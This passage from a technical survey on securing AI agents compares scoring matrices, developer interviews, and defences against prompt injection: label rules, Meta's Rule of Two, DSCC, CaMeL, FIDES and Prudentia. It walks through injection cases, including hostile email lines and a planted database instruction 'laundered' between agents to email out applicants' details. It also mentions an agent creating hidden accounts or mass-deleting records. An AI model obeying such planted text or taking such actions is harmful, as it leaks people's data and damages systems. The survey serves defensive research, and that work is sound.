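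AURA can also bring back the problem of old scores, because it saves time by storing its assessments and reusing the score when the same action comes up again. If the company has changed the model or added a tool since then, the stored score may be wrong. People can edit or delete these records, but they have to know that something relevant has changed. Satta Chiris and Mishra list benefits such as fewer accidental sign-ups, but they support them with an example rather than measurements, so it is unclear whether a high score predicts harm.

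### How developers at IBM ranked the risks

Better scores would matter little if developers ranked risks in some other way. To find out how they rank them, Lee, He and colleagues (2026), in *The Perils of Agency*, interviewed 35 IBM developers from different product teams. All of them built agents for users and had some experience dealing with the risks. Their products included agents for customer support, information technology and internal company services.

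Before the interview, each developer rated how relevant various risks were to their product. The researchers then picked five of the relevant ones at random and asked the developer to rank them and explain the order. Each developer also chose a risk their team had tried to reduce and drew a diagram of its causes, its consequences and the controls for each.

The developers mostly ranked risks by their effect on the product. They talked about whether a risk would make the agent worse at its task (14 of 35), put users off (13), cause serious failures after release (12), break regulations (11) or conflict with business goals (9). They paid less attention to wider effects, such as lost jobs. These numbers count the developers who raised each point and don't measure how much weight they gave it.

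They also considered whether they could do anything about the risk. Some ranked risks that nobody knew how to control above those with an easy solution. Giving hard problems more thought is reasonable, but a team that follows such a list from the top may leave easy, effective fixes until last.

Confidence in the current system also affected the rankings. One developer worried less about the agent inventing tool calls because the team used larger models and a method for guiding the agent's reasoning. That judgement may have been right at the time, but it is another score that could become outdated when the team changes its model.

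Ranking a risk highly didn't always lead to action. The most common obstacle, mentioned by 22 of 35 developers, was the engineering work, which continued after release because the controls needed maintenance. Fifteen described risks in parts of the system that they didn't consider their responsibility. One team depended on a tool whose owners had no plans to fix a vulnerability soon, so the team had to look for a workaround. Developers also mentioned controls that made the agent less useful (12), competing business priorities (10) and lack of time (9).

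Unclear responsibility is a particular problem when an attack combines tools. If one team owns the database and another owns the mail sender, each can truthfully say its tool works as intended. One developer's team managed a risk of this kind by stopping its agent from using a confidential sales database together with Google Search, because the company hadn't approved sending that data to Google.

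Even motivated teams had trouble judging whether their controls worked. Ten developers lacked good ways to assess risks, for example because they couldn't get enough realistic test cases from a client. Seventeen worried that their controls were unreliable, often because the controls themselves relied on language models. A new scoring formula would not solve these problems without better tests.

The results may not apply elsewhere, since all the developers worked for one company and described their own behaviour. They had also worked on these risks before, so other developers may be less aware of them. Lee and colleagues suggest that companies use simulated attacks to find risks that developers overlook, and that managers treat reducing risk as at least as important as commercial goals.

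### Tools that make the list longer

Automated threat-modelling tools such as TITO can now do much of the work of listing threats, which makes it practical to repeat the analysis whenever the system changes. But they speed up the listing step, which already produced more threats than teams could assess.

In the study at the first automotive company, the experts sometimes analysed one threat thoroughly in five minutes. At that rate, working through the 132 possible threats in an average student diagram would take 11 hours. Even if a program produces the list in a few seconds, the team still needs 11 hours to analyse it, and more if the program also adds pairs and chains of tools.

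The program may assign a severity to each entry, but it often lacks the information to rank the entries. The support company's code doesn't show that losing a supplier's contract would end an important partnership, or that a clerk checks every outgoing email by hand. If the program assigns severity by type of threat, it may give every case of information disclosure the same label, whether the case involves home addresses or opening hours.

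Automation is more useful when it groups the entries, for example by listing the 24 thefts under the two sensitive readers they depend on. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues have built a program that helps find the vulnerabilities relevant to an AI system as a whole. Before relying on any such tool, a team could test it on a system with known attacks and check whether it lists the dangerous ones near the top.

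### Where coarse scores still help

The objections to matrices are strongest when a team uses them to order a long list of similar threats, and weaker when it compares a few very different outcomes. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu, who examined Cox's criticism, accept that a matrix can help people discuss which risks are high and which are low.

A matrix can also reliably compare two outcomes when one is in a higher band for both likelihood and impact. If the ratings are correct, that outcome's risk must be greater. Cox's figure of less than 10% is for randomly chosen pairs, but a team can choose to rely on the matrix only for these clear cases.

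The ratings are more trustworthy when experienced people make them. Tuma and colleagues compared the two STRIDE teams' priorities with their own. At the company with security experts, 73% of the priorities matched. That team was particularly good at recognising minor threats but sometimes rated serious ones as medium, so its ratings were safer to use for setting aside minor threats than for ranking serious ones. At the less experienced company, only 32% matched, and the researchers lowered half of the team's priorities, typically from high to medium.

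The support company could therefore use a matrix for a handful of outcomes, such as the theft of customer records, a day without replies to customers and an occasional wrong delivery date. If the company rates the theft higher than the wrong date on both scales, the theft clearly deserves more effort. Ranking the 24 routes to the theft one by one would add little, and the company would do better to compare what each control prevents and what it costs.

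Some outcomes will fall into neighbouring cells, where a matrix is most likely to rank them in the wrong order. The company could treat two such outcomes as tied and start with the one cheaper to prevent.

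## Reducing the number of dangerous flows by design

A company that keeps a list of dangerous tool combinations has to extend it with every new tool. It can instead write one rule about data, such as "an agent that has read both outside text and private data may not send anything out". The program around the model applies this rule to every call, and the rule does not get longer as the agent gains tools. But the rule also blocks some legitimate tasks, and much of the research on such rules is about blocking fewer of them.

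### Three labels and eight states

To apply the rule, the program keeps three yes-or-no labels for each session: whether the agent has read untrusted content, whether it has read sensitive data, and whether it may make outbound calls. A session therefore has 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible states, and that number stays the same even when new tools multiply the possible ways to steal data.

The labels match the three parts of the lethal trifecta, so theft is possible only in the state where all three are "yes". The program keeps sessions out of that state by changing the outbound label to "no" as soon as the other two are "yes". A session begins with outbound calls allowed and nothing read, and may then read outside text, private data or both. Sessions therefore use four of the eight states. The other four are the unsafe state and three that occur only if the company turns off outbound calls earlier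 than the rule requires.

Ordinary code stores the labels outside the prompt, where hostile text can't change them, so the rule works even if the model follows every instruction it reads. The rule is also less restrictive than the smallest set of permanent restrictions, which would block a role in every session.

Somebody still has to record each new tool's roles, and finer distinctions add work. Each extra label, such as one for contracts or one for guests' messages, doubles the number of possible states. The program checks only the current state, but the people who write the rules have more cases to get right.

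### What the rule blocks at the support desk

The table applies the rule to six tasks, each in a new session.

| Task | Tools, in order | What the agent has read before the last call | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer a question about opening hours | Mail reader, mail sender | Outside text | Allowed |
| Check a parcel number from an email and reply | Mail reader, browser, mail sender | Outside text | Allowed |
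| Tell customers on a clerk's list that their parcels are late | Database, mail sender | Private data | Allowed |
| Summarise a contract on a clerk's screen | Shared drive | Nothing | Allowed |
| Post that summary in the team chat | Shared drive, team chat | Both | Blocked |
| Answer "Where is my order?" | Mail reader, database, mail sender | Both | Blocked |

The last task is the main reason the company bought the agent. A legitimate reply and a theft can use the same three calls, so the rule blocks both. Of the 120 possible sequences of three different tools, it blocks the 44 that permit a theft, along with any useful work the agent would have done with them.

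Changing the order of calls can sometimes let an agent complete part of a task that would otherwise be blocked. If a clerk asks about a customer's parcel, the agent can look up the order and then open the courier's page, because it hasn't read any outside text before requesting the page. Once the page arrives, the agent can report to the clerk but can't email the customer.

The company could have a clerk approve each reply about an order. It could also divide the work so that the model choosing the tool calls never reads the customer's email. More elaborate designs divide the work this way to recover some of the blocked tasks.

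### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns a similar rule into advice for developers. Until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have at most two of three properties in one session: processing untrusted input, having access to sensitive systems or private data, and being able to change state or communicate externally. An agent that needs all three should work under supervision, for example with a person approving its actions.

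Each of Meta's examples limits a different property. A travel assistant searches the web and has access to the user's private details, so a person confirms every booking and the assistant can't open web addresses it has made up. A research assistant browses freely, but in a sandbox that contains none of the user's logged-in accounts. A coding agent with access to production systems reads only material from authors the company trusts.

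Meta's third property is broader than an outbound label because it also covers changing state. Under Meta's rule, an agent that reads mail from strangers and can access order records shouldn't delete orders unsupervised, even though deleting them sends nothing out.

Meta's properties also describe what an agent *can* do, whereas session labels record what it has done. Under a strict reading, the support agent would lose one of its abilities before it read its first email. But Meta allows an agent to change configuration during a session. For example, it could browse the web first, then permanently lose the ability to communicate externally when it starts using internal systems.

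An agent with only two of the properties can still cause harm. Without access to private data, the support agent could obey a stranger's email and send abusive messages in the company's name. Meta acknowledges that the rule doesn't cover spam, agents' own mistakes or less serious results of prompt injection, such as false information in an answer. Meta reports no tests of the rule, so its effect on attacks and on useful work is unknown.

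### Combining the tools' policies

Developers who follow Meta's advice must work out for themselves which properties a set of tools has. Schneider and colleagues at Microsoft automate a related check with the Dynamic Security Control Compositor (DSCC). Every tool carries a written policy with six parts. Before a session starts, DSCC combines the policies of all the tools the agent requests, always taking the most restrictive value. The last column of this table shows the method applied to a database tool and an email tool from the researchers' catalogue.

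| Part of the policy | How DSCC combines it | Database and email together |
|---|---|---|
| Security controls, each set to allow, restrict or deny | The strictest setting of each | Three at "restrict", and boundary protection at "deny" |
| Sensitivity, from Public through Internal and Confidential to Restricted | The highest level | Confidential |
| Ban on sending data outside | Applies to all tools if one has it | No ban |
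| Direction of data flow | Outbound if any tool sends data out | Outbound |
| Network zones where the tool may run | Only the zones that all tools share | No limit listed |
| Longest session | The shortest time | 24 hours |

DSCC rejects this pair because it never allows a tool that sends data out in the same session as Confidential or Restricted data. The support agent's session would therefore not start.

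Schneider and colleagues prove that adding a tool never loosens the combined policy. If the existing tools have a combined sensitivity of C and a new tool has sensitivity c, the combined sensitivity becomes max(C, c), which can't be lower than C. Similarly, adding a value to a list can't raise its minimum, and adding a tool can't add a zone to the set that all tools share.

They conclude that a reviewer who has approved a chain of tools only has to assess what the next tool adds. This is reasonable for the rules, but a new tool can add risk without changing them. For example, a second tool for editing customer records might leave the combined policy unchanged while giving the agent another way to damage those records.

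Checking tools two at a time would miss some conflicts. Suppose one tool may run in the office or the data centre, another in the data centre or the cloud, and a third in the cloud or the office. Each pair shares a zone, but no zone allows all three. DSCC would reject this set because it combines all the policies at once. Schneider and colleagues note that only the zone check can produce such a case. Their example is constructed, and every blocked triple in their catalogue contains a blocked pair.

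### What DSCC's block counts measure

The catalogue's 32 tools share 16 policies. Schneider and colleagues ran every combination through DSCC in two modes. In clearance mode, the default, each tool must have clearance for the most sensitive data in the chain. Taint mode drops this requirement, so a tool rated Public may process Confidential data as long as the result keeps the Confidential label. Both modes keep sensitive data away from outbound tools.

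| Combinations | Total | Blocked in clearance mode | Blocked in taint mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs of policies | 120 | 95 (79.2%) | 51 (42.5%) |
| Triples of policies | 560 | 535 (95.5%) | 339 (60.5%) |
| Ordered pairs of tools | 992 | 704 (71.0%) | 322 (32.5%) |
| Triples of tools | 4,960 | 4,499 (90.7%) | 2,350 (47.4%) |

These figures measure how restrictive the rules are for one catalogue, not how many attacks DSCC would stop or how much work it would prevent.

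The counts depend on how the researchers labelled the tools. The email policy conflicts with every other policy. Of the remaining 15, six are Confidential, four Internal, three Public and two Restricted. Clearance mode allows only pairs at the same level, so it allows 15 + 6 + 3 + 1 = 25 pairs and blocks the other 95. In taint mode, the 12 policies that never send data out can all combine with one another, giving 66 pairs, and the three Public ones give 3 more, so 51 are blocked. A company that assigned different levels to the same tools would get different percentages, even if it faced the same attackers.

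Some of the blocks look excessive. For example, both modes forbid an agent to use the catalogue's web search and to-do list in the same session, because the search is a Public tool that sends data out and the to-do list is an Internal tool. Schneider and colleagues argue that a company can notice and correct an unnecessary block but can't undo a leak. This is a good reason to start strict, but a team that meets too many blocks may lower its sensitivity ratings until the blocks stop. The researchers want a central security team to set minimum levels because they expect tool developers to favour permissive policies for their own tools.

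DSCC also checks data during the session. Whenever the agent opens a file or record, the program looks up its sensitivity and raises the session's taint label if necessary. It never lowers the label. If the label bans sending data outside and the agent requests an outbound tool, the program ends the session.

The researchers demonstrated this in only three scenarios. In one, an agent used only public information and posted a summary to Slack. In the second, an agent read employees' salaries, and the program stopped it from uploading a file to the cloud. In the third, an agent read a restricted legal memo, and the program blocked its next call to an outside service.

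The Slack scenario appears to conflict with the checks DSCC makes before a session. The agent queried a database, whose policy is Confidential, and Slack sends data out, so DSCC should have rejected that set of tools at the start. If the company loosened the initial check to allow such sessions, DSCC would depend more on the run-time label, and three scenarios are too few to show how reliable that label is.

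DSCC labels data by sensitivity but not by whether an outsider could have written it. It can therefore stop an agent from mailing out customer records by mistake. The three-label rule would allow that mistake if no outside text had entered the session. But DSCC would not stop the agent from following instructions in a supplier's file to change internal records.

### CaMeL

The three-label rule blocks replies about orders because the same model reads the email and chooses the calls. Google DeepMind's CaMeL splits these jobs between two models. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes a planning model that sees the user's request and the tool descriptions, but none of the data the tools return. It writes a short program containing every call the agent may make. A second, quarantined model processes the untrusted data and has no tools.

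Suppose a clerk asks the support agent to answer the latest email about an order. The planning model might write a program with five steps:

1. Fetch the email.
2. Have the quarantined model copy out the order number.
3. Look up that order.
4. Have the quarantined model draft a reply.
5. Send the reply to the address on the order.

A hostile line in the email can spoil the draft, but it can't add a call to the program.

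The email can still supply harmful values. If the program replied to the sender instead of the address on the order, a stranger could email someone else's order number and receive that order's details. CaMeL addresses this by recording where each value came from and who may read it. *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes how a policy, written as a small piece of code, uses these records to allow or deny each tool call. At the support desk, a policy could refuse to send order details to anyone except the customer who placed the order. *CaMeLoT* is a successor to CaMeL that also checks the plan before it runs.

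Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL without such policies, so their results show the effect of separating the models alone. They adapted AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking, travel and chat tasks with planted hostile instructions, to systems of several agents. Averaged over five models, attacks succeeded in 12.9% of 949 attacked tasks without CaMeL and 0.2% with CaMeL in every agent. For GPT-4.1, the rate fell from 36.1% to 0.5%. No attack succeeded against GPT-5.5 even without CaMeL, but they warn that attackers who adapt to the model might succeed.

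All the attacks that still succeeded passed from one agent to another. In a separate demonstration, a user asked a coordinating agent to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague on Slack. The applicant database contained a hostile instruction to email the applicants' details to an outsider. The coordinator treated the database's contents as data but included them in its request to a notification agent. That agent's planning model treated the whole request as trusted and added the email to its program. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering.

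The multi-CaMeL design sends instructions and data to the next agent through separate channels. The program running each agent's plan rejects any instruction that contains a value returned by a tool. None of the benchmark's attacks succeeded against this design, but with 949 attacked tasks per model, that result is compatible with a success rate of up to about 0.4% on similar attacks.

CaMeL may reduce task performance more than *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) suggests. The paper describes it as stopping nearly all of AgentDojo's attacks with "comparable task performance". But when Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL on 112 industrial maintenance tasks that required several agents, it lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points. The loss was 13.4 points for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. Multi-CaMeL added 3.2 points to the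 average loss, but less than one point for the two strongest models.

Most failures occurred because the planning model had to finish writing its program before it saw any data. If a customer's email asks for a refund as well as a delivery date, a program written only for delivery dates has no step for the refund.

CaMeL's tracking is also incomplete. Peters-Gill and colleagues accept a criticism by Garby, Gordon and Sands that a value may keep its trusted label even when untrusted data determined whether the program changed it. Multi-CaMeL has the same flaw because it extends the same software. Even with perfect tracking, an outsider's text can determine which branch of the program runs. The outsider can't add a branch, because the planning model wrote them all, but may be able to trigger the most damaging one.

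### FIDES

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft design that lets the planning model choose each call after the previous one returns, without requiring a finished plan. The program replaces untrusted results with variable names, so the model can pass an email to another tool without reading it. The model can also ask an isolated model a question about the email. If it opens the email itself, the session counts as untrusted from then on. The paper suggests limiting the isolated model to a yes-or-no answer, since a single "yes" is unlikely to carry a hostile instruction.

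Each piece of data carries one label that records whether it is trusted and another that lists who may read it. Anything derived from several pieces is untrusted if any of them is, and only people who may read all of them may read the result. For example, if a customer and the clerks may read an order, and a supplier and the clerks may read a contract, only the clerks may read a summary of both. The program enforces policies based on these labels, such as allowing a bank transfer only if no untrusted data influenced the decision to make it.

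On AgentDojo, Costa and colleagues counted 152 successful attacks on a basic agent running GPT-4o, 21 on FIDES with its policy checks off, and none with the checks on. The basic agent also suffered no successful attacks when it used the checks, so the checks provide the security. Hiding data serves mainly to recover lost work, as the percentage of tasks completed without an attack shows:

| Type of task | Basic agent, no checks | Basic agent, with checks | FIDES, with checks |
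|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Averaged over the four types, the checks cut the basic agent's completion rate from 84% to 42%, and FIDES raised it to 50%. In travel, FIDES did worse than the basic agent because the policies rarely interfered with those tasks, while GPT-4o often made mistakes with the variables. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks. Costa and colleagues report a 6.3% utility loss with o1, but they measured it with the policy checks off, so it doesn't show how much utility is lost when the checks are on.

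The attacks all failed partly because the data labels were unusually good. The researchers marked a type of data as untrusted if at least one attack in the benchmark used it. A company has no such list of future attacks, so its labels would probably miss some.

### Counting approvals as well as completed tasks

Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, put the loss from defences such as CaMeL and FIDES at up to 30% of AgentDojo tasks. However, they consider the usual comparison unfair because it counts a task as failed if a defended agent needs a person's approval, while the undefended agent acts as though a person had approved everything. Many companies require approval for consequential actions anyway, and reliable labels could make some of those approvals unnecessary.

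They therefore count how many approvals an agent needs. On AgentDojo, basic label checks reduced this number by a factor of up to 1.5 without reducing the number of completed tasks. Their design, Prudentia, builds on FIDES but gives the planning model the policies, so that the model can avoid steps that would need approval. Prudentia needed up to 1.9 times fewer approvals than FIDES and completed up to 9% more tasks without any approvals.

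Prudentia also lets a person endorse data instead of approving individual actions. If an email contains ten tasks, the user can mark the email as trusted once instead of confirming ten calls. But if the user overlooks a hostile line in the email, the agent may carry it out without another check. The researchers counted approvals in runs without attacks and assumed that people would approve every action in a successful run, so the results don't show how often people would endorse something harmful.

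*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) compares the FIDES policy, which considers everything in the session, with a new, narrower policy based on the origin of each action and its inputs. Agents completed 33.2% of AgentDojo tasks under the FIDES policy and 62.5% under the new one. Attacks succeeded less than 1% of the time under either policy. The test didn't use the FIDES planner, which hides untrusted data to keep the session trusted, so the results probably understate how well the full FIDES design performs. Still, they suggest that a policy can recover much of the work lost under session-wide rules by tracking individual values.

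When a policy blocks an action, the program in *APPA* (2026) searches for a permitted way to continue the task without loosening the labels.

Showing the planning model more information creates its own risks. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapted FIDES for agents that operate a computer through its screen. The program hid even yes-or-no answers from the planning model, which left it unable to respond to what was on the screen, so the researchers let it see those answers. But enough yes-or-no questions can reveal everything in a hidden document, so they let the model reuse a hidden value at most five times. Five yes-or-no answers can distinguish at most 32 possibilities.

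### Labels that are wrong or spread too far

All these designs, including the three-label rule, depend on correct labels. The support company treats its customer database as private but trusted, although customers may be able to type delivery notes into their own records. If they can, a hostile note would enter the session without setting the untrusted label, and the agent could still send mail. Labels that list permitted readers can also be wrong. FIDES uses an email's sender and recipients to infer who may read it, but Costa and colleagues note that someone may have shared it more widely.

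The memory store also has to keep the label with each note after the session ends. Otherwise, text from a supplier's price list would count as the company's own in the next session.

But labels that persist also spread. Suppose outsiders wrote 5% of the documents on the shared drive, and the program marks any session that loads one of them as untrusted. If a search returns ten random documents, there is about a 40% chance that at least one is from an outsider. With 50 documents, the chance is 92%. If the agent saves a summary of these documents, the summary is untrusted too, and so is anything based on it. Eventually almost every session starts with restrictions, and the agent can do little without approval.

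The company could remove labels after checking the data, for example with a program that looks for prompt injection. Costa and colleagues warn that this can weaken the guarantee, because the program can miss an attack.

### Approvals people stop reading

When a rule blocks useful work, the usual solution is to ask a person to approve the action. Goel rates human approval as the most secure option for sensitive operations but the worst for an agent's autonomy, and warns of approval fatigue. Meta also acknowledges that a user may confirm a warning without reading it. These concerns are plausible, but neither source includes measurements of how quickly people become careless.

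The support company could expect many requests, because the agent's most common task is replying to customers about their orders. Developers who already hesitate to use controls that make an agent less useful would then have another reason to turn off the rule.

Fewer, more informative approval requests might help. If a request shows that order details would go to an address that doesn't match the order, the clerk has something specific to check, which a request to approve "send mail" doesn't provide.

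### Harm without an outbound call

Suppose a clerk asks the support agent to delete duplicate customer records, and the agent deletes every customer who shares a surname with someone else. The agent has read no outside text and sent nothing out. The three-label rule wouldn't block the deletion, and DSCC's checks on outgoing data wouldn't apply to it.

FIDES and the Rule of Two cover part of this problem because they also restrict actions that change something. If a hostile email told the agent to delete the records, the FIDES policy on consequential actions would block the call, provided the company had classed deletion as consequential. But when a trusted clerk makes the request and the model misunderstands it, the labels correctly mark the request as trusted, so the policy allows the call.

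Goel gives other examples of harm that remains inside the system, such as an agent that changes a production configuration file or creates a hidden account for an attacker to use later. Rules about data flow do little to repair such changes. To limit the damage, the support company could keep deleted records for 30 days or cap how many the agent can delete at once.
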